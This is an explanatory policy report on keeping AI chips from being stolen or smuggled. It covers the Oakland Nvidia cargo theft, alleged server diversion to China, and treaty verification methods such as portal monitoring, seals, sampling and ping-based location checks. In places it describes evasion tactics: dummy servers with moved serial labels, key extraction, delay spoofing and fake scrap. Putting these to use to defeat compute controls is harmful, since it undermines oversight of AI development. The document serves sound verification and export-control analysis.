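In Oakland, California, on August 29, 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia goods worth $11.4 million for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas, but never arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026) says police lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, in southern California, and had reported no arrests by early November. The reports don't specify which products or chips were on the pallets, according to Infobae's *Un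 camión con USD 11,4 millones en equipos de Nvidia desapareció* (2026), although some headlines call the cargo GPUs.

The truck's contents are unknown. In a bad case, if it carried only DGX B300 servers at the American price, $11.4 million would buy about 20 servers, or roughly 165 chips counting the leftover fraction of a server. This may be too many for six pallets, since each would have to hold three or four heavy servers.

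Nvidia's specifications for an eight-chip B300 system give a top speed of about 36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format. That figure assumes the chips can skip half of the arithmetic, which ordinary training doesn't allow. Halving it and dividing by eight gives about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for each chip, a little over twice the speed of an H100. At the 40 percent utilization used earlier, the time to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is

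10²⁴ ÷ (165 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or about 78 days.

Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, it would take about 31 days. A single truckload could therefore break the draft's limit on new models within one 90-day reporting period, if the thieves or their customers had the buildings, power and engineers to use the chips. Even one server would have to be declared, because its eight chips equal about 18 H100s and the draft allows only 16 to go undeclared.

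The delay in reporting the theft is also worrying, since early detection is supposed to make chip theft the easier problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, the theft was reported to Oakland police on September 13, 15 days after the truck left. Running continuously for those 15 days, 165 B300 chips could perform almost 2 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice what the draft allows for further training of an older model. In practice, the thieves would have spent much of that time moving and installing the servers.

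### Lawful purchases that end up elsewhere

The largest known losses involve chips being bought and then diverted, rather than taken in a break-in or hijacking. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the department, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, ostensibly for its own use. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

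An indictment alleges that the group filled a storage site with dummy servers, which looked real but didn't work, and moved serial-number labels from the real servers to the dummies so that inspectors would find the numbers they expected. A court would have to test these claims. If they are true, inspectors visited the right building and checked the right numbers without learning that the real servers were gone.

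Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They used false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

These sums are far larger than any in the reports of cargo theft. The $510 million in the Super Micro case equals about 45 loads like the one from Oakland, and is about two thirds more than Verisk's estimate for all cargo stolen in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026. At $550,000 per server, it would have bought about 930 servers with 7,400 chips, or more if the servers were cheaper. Even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, 7,400 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

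Estimates of total smuggling are rough because smugglers hide their sales. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even if the Oakland truck carried only AI servers, the central estimate would equal about 850 such loads, and the lowest about 60.

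Diverters can operate on this scale because the seller cooperates, knowingly or not. Someone with a plausible company and a bank account can order thousands of servers at once and have the manufacturer deliver them, while a hijacker has to steal another truck for every 20. Diverters pay the American price, but a Chinese price of twice that leaves plenty for bribes, dummy servers and profit. The registered owner isn't missing anything, so nobody reports a theft to the police.

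Diverted servers would also complicate a treaty, even if China declared all the chips it held, because a registry built from sales records would place those servers in Southeast Asia. To detect the diversion, inspectors would have to compare both countries' declarations and find either an extra server in China or a missing one in Southeast Asia. The alleged dummy servers were meant to hide that servers were missing.

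### Working data centers and retired chips

There seems to be no well-documented public case of thieves taking many AI chips from the racks of a working data center, but older burglaries show that it could happen. In 2007, masked men cut through a wall at a Chicago data center run by the hosting company C I Host, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers. This was reportedly at least the fourth break-in there in about two years. Twenty DGX B300 servers would be worth about as much as the Oakland load.

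Cryptocurrency mines are a closer comparison because they also house expensive processors that someone else could use. Between December 2017 and January 2018, burglars took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centers in Iceland. A security guard was among the people police arrested. The computers were still missing when a court convicted the group a year later.

The lack of recent cases is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that nobody steals chips from AI data centers. A cargo theft usually involves a shipper, a trucking company, an insurer and the police, any of whom may talk to reporters. An operator that finds a few chips missing can keep quiet, and may prefer to if it has a license to protect or customers to reassure, though large losses would be harder to hide.

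There is even less public evidence about retired chips. Until recently, an operator might have treated a five-year-old server as scrap, but A100 prices have risen, so old servers are now worth stealing or diverting too. These servers leave the data center with the operator's permission, often through a resale or recycling company. If that company sells them to a buyer who sends them abroad, the data center's guards would not detect it.

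### Where the chain is weakest

Chips are most vulnerable to ordinary thieves during shipping, including while loads wait in warehouses and yards. But the most chips are lost through sales to buyers who lie about who will use them or where. In both cases, the most effective schemes deceive a company into handing over the chips willingly. For example, a dispatcher accepts a driver's false papers, or a manufacturer accepts a customer's false declaration.

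A plan centered on the data center protects chips at the stage where the public record shows the fewest losses. Better fences and cameras do nothing for a server that disappears on the way there, and little for one whose owner never intended to install it. To prevent the losses seen so far, a government or operator would get more from checking buyers and drivers properly and having the destination promptly confirm each server's arrival. In the Oakland case, a call from Fort Worth on the day the truck was due could have started the search much earlier.

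Data centers may suffer few thefts because they are already hard to rob, so the low number of thefts doesn't show that they need less protection. If freight became more secure, thieves would reconsider data centers. Most chips also spend far longer in a rack than on a truck. The gangs in these reports rank no higher than the middle of RAND's scale of attackers, with criminal syndicates and insiders. Their failure to rob AI data centers is very weak evidence of what a capable state could do, particularly one that controls the territory where the data center stands.

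The Super Micro allegations are more relevant to a treaty than the highway robberies because they involve an owner who wants to deceive the inspectors. Current security may well be enough to stop burglars, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. But the collaboration they call for has to include a way to verify that the server in the rack is the one on the list if it is to prevent diversion.

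## How can inspectors and operators show that no chips have left a site?

An inspector can't watch every chip in a data center for years. The usual proposal is to count the chips once and then keep track of whatever crosses the site's boundary, as an auditor would with the stock in a warehouse. At any time,

chips that should be present = first count + recorded arrivals − recorded departures

If inspectors later count fewer chips than the records show, either someone has removed chips without recording it or the records are wrong. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how governments could track AI chips this way, mostly with methods they already use for uranium and missiles. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers.

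### The register and the first count

The operator writes the chip register, since it knows what it has installed. The host country collects the registers from all its operators and passes them on, and foreign inspectors check them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to produce the first version. The register must list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them, which help determine whether the chips can work together on a training run.

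A register makes lying harder, though it doesn't detect anything by itself. If a state declares the number of chips in each building, Baker points out, a visit to a single building can expose a lie. To disprove a national total, a rival would need to know about most of the state's sites. Inspectors can also compare the register with the chip maker's sales records. The register fails if an operator leaves chips out from the start, because nobody will notice if an unlisted chip later disappears.

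Foreign inspectors carry out the first count. The operator's technicians open the racks for them, and the host country guarantees access. The inspectors have to confirm that the listed chips are there and that no unlisted ones are. An operator could hide extra chips among declared servers, in a storeroom or in a secret room, or move them around the building ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes counting whole server rooms, comparing the building with its floor plans, and posting some inspectors at the doors while others work inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, already verifies floor plans during and after construction.

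A full count is tedious but manageable. At five minutes per server, a team of two would take about 130 working days to check all 12,500 servers, and ten teams would take about 13. Someone could move servers during the count, so the inspectors would have to seal each room as they finished it. Counting a sample would be quicker, but any error in the starting number would carry over into every later comparison.

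### A closed fence with few exits

After the first count, the operator keeps a fence around the site and sends everything through a few exits, called portals. Foreign inspectors watch the fence and the portals. The host country gives them visas and the legal right to stop trucks. Arms control specialists call this perimeter and portal monitoring.

The United States and the Soviet Union used this method under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors moved there to make sure that only permitted missiles came out, and Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket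 motors for the banned American Pershing II. The treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for 13 years.

The inspectors lived near the plants and worked around the clock. According to Baker, anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a portal, with advance notice. There the inspectors could look at it, measure its length, weigh it and, when necessary, X-ray it. They had sensors or cameras along the fence and their own power supply, so nobody could disable their equipment by cutting the electricity. The rules banned open tunnels out of the plant and required notice of incoming helicopters and cranes. The inspectors couldn't enter the plant or, as Scher and colleagues note, go inside the trucks, but up to eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened and look inside.

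START I, a 1991 treaty that limited long-range missiles and bombers, kept portal monitoring for plants that assembled mobile long-range missiles. Baker counts three monitored plants in all. START I also allowed short visits to other sites, during which inspectors, accompanied by host-country escorts, could patrol the boundary, stand at the exits and check departing vehicles. Its successor, New START, dropped the resident inspectors and relied on visits. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest New START's limit of 18 highly structured inspections a year as a model for data centers. That would work for occasional checks of a declaration, but it wouldn't show that no chips had left between visits.

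Portal monitoring would limit what inspectors could spy on, because they could work at a data center's gate without seeing screens or code. The inspectors at Votkinsk also stayed outside, and they learned little about how the Soviets built missiles. Data center inspectors would still have to go inside for the first count of chips. The missile inspectors didn't need a count because they only had to show that no banned missile came out.

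AI chips are harder to monitor this way because they are much smaller than missiles. A missile stage is several meters long and weighs tons, so the inspectors could ignore cars, briefcases and people. An eight-chip server fits in a van, and a chip module without its heat sink fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to check every vehicle, crate and bag, along with any roof hatch or cable duct wide enough to pass a module through. Contractors, tools, packaging and failed parts also move steadily through a working data center.

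Bag checks don't have to be perfect, because a single stolen chip hardly matters and a thief who carried out one or two modules at a time would need hundreds of trips to collect a thousand. Inspections under the INF Treaty had less room for error, since a single banned missile would have broken the treaty. Scher and Thiergart rate portal monitoring as highly feasible and think countries could set it up in under two years. They expect existing fences and cameras to be enough, which seems right for truckloads, but most operators would probably need something closer to airport security to catch chips carried out in backpacks.

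### Checks on everything that leaves

When hardware leaves lawfully, the operator's guards open the crate, and a foreign inspector compares the contents with an approved list. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, and approval before it begins. Inspectors may watch the move. For transfers abroad, both countries must coordinate the route, custody and receipt.

These checks detect anyone who tries to take chips through the gate without permission, and they create a record to compare with the destination's. They fail if the thief has bribed the inspector, or if the crate's contents don't match its label. The draft also lets countries move chips in an emergency and report it afterward. A state that wanted to empty a site could claim to fear a fire or an attack, so inspectors would need the right to travel with the trucks.

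### Cameras and seals

Cameras and seals save inspectors from recounting every chip. If a rack's seal is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody has opened the rack, the last count of its chips still holds. The IAEA applies the same reasoning to stored nuclear material, partly to reduce the number of visits.

The operator already has cameras, but foreign inspectors would have little reason to trust its recordings. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips. The footage could show someone removing a server, swapping in a different one or tampering with its parts. A thief could defeat the cameras by feeding in an old recording, blocking their view or working in a blind spot. The IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on its cameras and authenticates the data they send. Each seal has a unique identifier so that a thief cannot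 break it and fit an identical one.

Scher and colleagues cite IAEA totals of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. With four servers to a rack, sealing every rack at the example site would take 3,125 seals, about an eighth of the 25,000 that, by Baker's account, the IAEA checks in a year. Technicians would also have to break a seal whenever a server needed repair. Seals therefore make most sense on spare hardware, closed rooms and racks that seldom need attention.

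A tamper-evident or tamper-resistant enclosure around each server would do more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists designing and manufacturing such enclosures among the engineering problems researchers still have to solve.

The record of nuclear safeguards is somewhat encouraging for chips, although nuclear material is easier to track. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. But IAEA inspectors repeatedly missed facilities that states hadn't declared. Counting, cameras and seals may have deterred states from diverting material from declared sites, or states may have found it easier to cheat at secret ones.

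### How many chips to recount

Inspectors can repeat the count with a random sample. Suppose they check n chips out of N. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of turning up in the sample, so it escapes notice with a probability of 1 − n/N. If d chips are missing, all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors choose p, the chance they want of finding at least one gap, and set the probability of total escape equal to 1 − p. Solving for n gives

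n = N(1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

For the example site and a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, the formula gives these numbers:

| Missing chips | Share of the site | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 |

Baker's version of the formula allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice. It gives almost the same number of checks for the larger thefts, but about 30,000 for ten missing chips.

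One team could make 300 checks in a few days, so sampling is a quick way to detect the loss of a thousand chips. The amount of checking needed depends on how the chips were taken. If a thief took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft by opening about 37 random servers and checking all eight chips in each. If the thief took 125 whole servers, inspectors would have to visit about 296 server positions for the same chance. They could spot an empty position at a glance unless someone had filled it with a dummy.

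The inspectors have to draw the sample themselves and reveal it at the last moment. Otherwise the operator could replace missing chips in the sample with servers borrowed from another site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an airport with international flights. That may be long enough to truck in borrowed servers, so someone would have to watch the gate from the moment the visit became known. Baker also proposes a minimum time that newly arrived chips must stay at a site, so that an operator can't keep claiming that the chips on the inspectors' list have just left.

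A gap doesn't prove theft. If the register contained 100 innocent errors, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about a quarter of the time. Before the first inspection, the parties would need to agree on how long the operator gets to explain a gap and how many unexplained gaps count as a violation.

### Small thefts, repeated

A thief who takes a few chips at a time could avoid detection by random sampling for months. Suppose a technician takes ten chips a week from the example site, and inspectors check 300 random chips every three months. At the first inspection, 130 chips are missing, and the inspectors have a 32 percent chance of detecting the theft. By the third inspection, the chance that they have detected it at least once is 90 percent, but 390 chips are gone. That is more than the roughly 320 H100s needed to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

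Exit checks work better here because the thief has to pass them every time. Even if guards had only a 10 percent chance of catching each weekly theft, the technician would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 39 weeks undetected. This calculation assumes that the chance of being caught each week doesn't depend on what happened in earlier weeks. That assumption fails if the technician has bribed a guard or found an unwatched door, because a method that works once will then probably work every week.

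For this reason, inspectors would want to rotate staff between posts and give employees a safe way to report colleagues. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the measures countries could introduce soonest, because they need no new technology. They caution that how well these measures work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal those accomplices stay.

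Sampling the racks is still a useful check on the exit controls. If exit records show no losses but the racks have unexplained gaps, chips are leaving the site without being recorded.

### Is it the same chip?

The checks described so far assume that inspectors can identify individual chips. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors catalog each chip's identifier and match it to the declared inventory. But a printed serial number can be moved with a heat gun, as prosecutors allege smugglers did in the Super Micro case. A number displayed on a screen is little more reliable if the operator controls the software that displays it.

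One stronger check uses a secret key inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with its key to produce a digital signature, and the inspector checks the signature against a public list from the manufacturer. A dummy chip can't produce a valid signature without the key. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it, and they suspect that a very capable state could extract it. A simpler trick is to have the dummy pass the random number over the network to the real chip somewhere else and return its signature. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network during the test. If no inspector is in the room, the operator also has to prove the chip's location remotely.

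An inspector could identify a chip by its physical fingerprint, such as tiny marks on the package or small differences in the electrical behavior of its circuits. This method doesn't depend on a secret, because no two chips leave the factory exactly alike and a forger would have to reproduce flaws that even the manufacturer can't control. However, someone has to record the fingerprint before the chip could go missing, preferably at the factory. Checking it later may mean taking the server apart, and heat and wear could alter some of the features.

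The inspector can also test the server's computing power. With the network unplugged, the inspector enters a fresh random problem that fills the memory of all eight chips and keeps them busy for a minute at full speed. A decoy built from cheap parts would run out of memory or take far too long. Passing the test shows that the server itself has the right amount of computing power, but not which chips provide it. That is nearly enough for a treaty that limits computing power, since a country gains nothing by swapping one H100 for another. The operator could still move the same servers from room to room to have them counted twice, so the inspector has to seal or tag each one after it passes.

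A test computation takes the server out of service for several minutes, while a key check takes seconds. Inspectors could check keys across the whole sample and run the computation on a few servers they pick on the spot. Neither test works on a chip that has failed.

### Repairs and scrap

A thief's best excuse for taking chips out of a building is that they are broken. If 5 percent of the chips at the example site failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 14 would need replacing every day. An operator that declared working chips broken at the same rate could remove a thousand of them in ten weeks with paperwork that looked normal.

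Scher and colleagues' draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. It prohibits destroying chips without oversight and requires permission to sell salvaged parts. The operator would log each failure, with the chip's identity, the date and the technician's name, and lock the chip in a store that the operator and inspectors can open only together. The host country would license the scrapyard. An inspector would watch the chips being shredded or accompany them to the repair shop.

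If 14 chips fail each day and each transfer requires two weeks' notice, that store would hold about 190 chips, 12 times the number of H100s that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. The store therefore needs its own camera.

The procedure is weak at confirming that a scrapped chip is genuine. A dead chip can't sign a message or run a test, so only its physical fingerprint can distinguish it from a fake. If the inspectors have no fingerprint on file, an operator could shred a convincing fake and keep the real chip. The inspectors could at least send a random sample of the scrap to a laboratory before destroying it.

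Baker suggests that countries could instead store old chips until they are obsolete. That looks less attractive now that old chips are worth smuggling.

### What a power meter can show

Inspectors can easily measure a site's electricity use without entering the server rooms, and a drop might suggest that chips are missing. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 12,500 servers at the example site would draw up to about 130 megawatts before cooling.

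A thousand chips account for about 1.3 megawatts, or 1 percent of the site's total. The site's consumption ordinarily varies by more than that as jobs start and stop, chips wait for data, and cooling takes more power on hot afternoons. An operator could also hide the loss by running the remaining chips harder or plugging in electric heaters. Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of a site's energy use may reveal only large violations.

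Meters on individual racks give a clearer signal. In a rack of four servers, removing one lowers the maximum power draw by a quarter. A heater inside a dummy server would make up the difference, but to look convincing, its power would have to rise and fall with the other servers' workloads.

Power meters are more useful for checking what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the operator declares its computations and inspectors compare them with the total computing implied by the site's power use. If a large share of that total is unaccounted for, someone may be running a secret job on chips that never left their racks. This approach depends on predicting how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. For now, a meter at the site's electrical supply could show that a hall of supposedly idle chips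 is running, or that a fifth of the site has stopped drawing power.

### Staff, cost and the case for fewer sites

Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends, leave and sickness, so the 30 inspectors that each side could station under the INF Treaty could fill about six posts. A large data center would need inspectors at the loading dock, at the staff entrance, in the camera room and inside with the repair crews, so a team of 30 is a reasonable first guess.

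Far fewer inspectors could be enough under a friendlier arrangement. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two people can't guard a gate overnight, but they can review the operator's records and make surprise checks. That may satisfy an exporting country that trusts the operator, but a treaty partner would want the larger team.

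Published estimates of inspection costs per site are hard to find. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year, including housing and travel, a team of 30 would cost $7.5 million a year. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so the team's annual cost would be around 0.25 percent of the value of the chips. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the same team's annual cost would be almost a quarter of the value of the chips.

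Sampling doesn't favor large sites in the same way. Inspectors need about 300 checks in total to find a theft of 1,000 chips from a country's stock of 100,000, whether the chips are in one building or 20. But more sites do require more gates, fences and night shifts.

This is the main practical argument for gathering chips in fewer places. Under the draft, large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. If there were too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could order further consolidation. Under the draft, countries should also avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, although Scher and colleagues concede that this may create more problems than it prevents.

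Baker compared the worldwide inspection workload with that of the IAEA, which carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time ranged from 100 to 1,000 large data centers, and he expected far fewer to hold advanced AI chips. He also calculated that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a serious violation. He thinks the IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items a year. He assumed a violation of at least 10,000 chips, far larger than the thefts that would matter under the draft treaty, but he also assumed a world with 2.5 billion chips. With ten million chips and 1,000 missing, the formula gives about 23,000 checks per round. Counting chips looks affordable under either set of assumptions, but round-the-clock guards at hundreds of small sites would cost much more.

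Consolidating chips takes time and adds risk. The receiving sites may first need new buildings and power lines, and thieves could target any truckload on the way. Once the chips are together, a fire, a power failure or a missile can disable far more of a country's computing at once. Scher and colleagues count part of this vulnerability as an advantage, because other countries could more easily shut down the computing of a state that broke the agreement, but a government that has to accept the risk may disagree.

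A large site also puts more chips under the control of a corrupt manager, or of a host country that expels the inspectors. The draft's technical body would have to weigh that risk against the cost of guarding more gates. If the example site's 100,000 chips were divided among four sites of 25,000 in different countries, no single government could seize more than a quarter of them. Monitoring the four sites would take 120 inspectors and about $30 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what the chips cost.

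## Can chips prove their own location?

Guards and inspectors can show that chips haven't left a building, but they can't track a chip that has. Several proposals would address this by having each AI chip answer messages from servers in known places. The chip's response time sets a maximum distance from each server, so an exporting country could check on a chip in Malaysia without sending anyone there.

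### How the delay method works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describe much the same procedure:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it would for an inspector in the room, and sends it back.
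3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. If several landmarks do this, the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

The conversion relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the computer that sent the challenge. A dummy server could pass a plain signature check by forwarding the challenge to a real chip on another continent, but its reply would arrive too late to pass this timing check.

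A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a reply can be slow even from a nearby chip because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives the example of data that traveled about 11,050 kilometers between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 kilometers apart. It also found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 kilometers. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so a reply that slow could come from anywhere on Earth.

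Each extra millisecond in the round trip, including any time the chip spends producing its signature, adds 100 kilometers to the limit, so the method can usually identify a country or region but not a building. IAPS estimates the method's precision at between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, depending on the calculation used and how many landmarks are nearby.

That is often enough for export controls, which mainly require that a chip stay out of certain countries. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 kilometers from Seoul. A signal through fiber needs at least 6 milliseconds for the round trip, so a chip that answers a landmark in Seoul within 5 milliseconds isn't in Qingdao. A smuggler could get a faster reply with a radio link, because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. Ruling that out would require a reply within 4 milliseconds.

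Strict limits cause false alarms. When IAPS tried the faster speed on real network measurements, it concluded that chips at their declared locations might fail the test more than half the time. A regulator can loosen the limit to allow for ordinary traffic, but a smuggler with a private cable could then exploit the looser limit. IAPS estimated that a dedicated fiber between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of a few hundred servers. Placing more landmarks close to data centers is a better solution because chips at their declared locations can then pass a strict test.

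A chip's location is easier to fake when the system estimates its actual position rather than just a maximum distance. An attacker can make the chip appear to be somewhere else by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites research in which such delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of going undetected. An attacker who hacks the landmarks can also report false times.

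### Satellites and sealed enclosures

A GPS receiver can be accurate to about 3 meters, but it needs an antenna and a clear signal from the sky, and AI chips sit in metal racks indoors. More seriously, the receiver works out its position from signals that anyone nearby can imitate. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers built the equipment to do this for about $200. Faking a position is harder with the delay method because the landmark times the chip's reply, and a distant chip can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

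The delay method's main weakness is the chip's secret key. Someone who keeps a chip for a long time may be able to extract its key and put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark. That computer could then answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in another country. Scher and Thiergart consider key protection the main security issue for such location checks.

One proposed remedy is to place a separate secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The secure processor could hold the key and sign the replies. It could also record what is in the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, which would help inspectors check what the chip is doing. The enclosure wouldn't make the distance measurement more precise, and it would probably make repairs awkward.

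In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They estimated two to four years for the delay method, also called ping-based tracking. The enclosure still seems to be a research project, since Baker and colleagues listed it among the unsolved engineering problems in 2025. Work on the delay method has moved faster. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia released its own tracking software about 18 months after Scher and Thiergart's report. But Scher and Thiergart's estimates were for a system that could withstand a capable state, a much higher standard than the H100 version or Nvidia's software has to meet.

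In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose using each chip's hardware fingerprint instead of the key to identify it during the location check. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A method that makes no errors in small tests could still be wrong once in a thousand checks, which would mean 100 errors each time a site checked 100,000 chips.

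### What the method adds to guards and inspectors

A smuggler is unlikely to connect a stolen chip to the internet and let it reveal its location, so the most common warning would probably be that a chip stops responding. Someone would then have to ask the registered owner where it is. If landmarks contacted each chip daily, a government could learn of a large theft within a day or so, well before the thieves could finish a large training run.

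A chip's silence is useful evidence of theft only if chips rarely go silent for other reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about nine a week to breakdowns. If a thousand chips suddenly went silent, it would be obvious. A technician who stole ten a week would roughly double the normal losses, which an attentive auditor might notice after a month or two. But the study recorded only about five replacements a year, so the true rate could be quite different. Power cuts and network faults would also cause many more brief silences.

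The method would probably also have exposed the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case, because none of them could have answered.

As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip can't respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method wouldn't detect a hijacked truck. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would help, though thieves might still have a head start of several weeks. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Thieves would find these devices harder to fake than the tracking app on the Texas-bound truck.

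For chips that stay offline, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This requires no network or secret key, but embassy staff would need training to recognize fakes. Avellar and Grunewald rate the idea highly effective. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, considers pings more robust than mail-in inspections and recommends combining pings with visits to investigate suspicious results.

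CSET expects such a system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET is also more cautious than IAPS about the price. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar figure for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest annual figure is only slightly more than the value of the cargo on the Oakland truck.

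The delay method is much less useful for a treaty. IAPS thinks it would probably deter companies that want to avoid getting caught, but not a state that doesn't mind getting caught. A state can also keep chips for years while its best engineers try to extract the keys. A rival would therefore have little reason to rely on signed replies from that state's data centers unless inspectors had also counted the chips, in which case the replies would add fairly little.

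### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia privately demonstrated a location feature in 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the feature would be an optional update that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It became part of Fleet Intelligence, a product that has been generally available since May 2026. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) says the service is free for those who own, operate or rent data center chips. Operators also use it for maintenance, such as spotting idle machines and failing parts.

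The operator installs a program that sends data about the chips in its servers to Nvidia's cloud. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program's code is public and that the program can read data from the chips but not change how they work. The program supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only chips from the two later generations can use it to prove cryptographically that they are genuine, so the assurance is weaker for the many H100s already in use.

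The software was voluntary until November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted at the time that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where they are.

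Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. The largest clusters hold several times that number, so coverage is still small. The company also plans to inspect sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also hasn't given a start date or said precisely how auditors will verify location. It is hard to find public evidence that other chip makers have run trials or that governments have tested the delay method themselves.

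### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have some way of detecting diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by October the Senate's annual defense bill included a companion version.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defense bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed had agreed too. Her sources were unnamed, and Congress had yet to release or pass the final text. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the bill's chances of becoming law look good.

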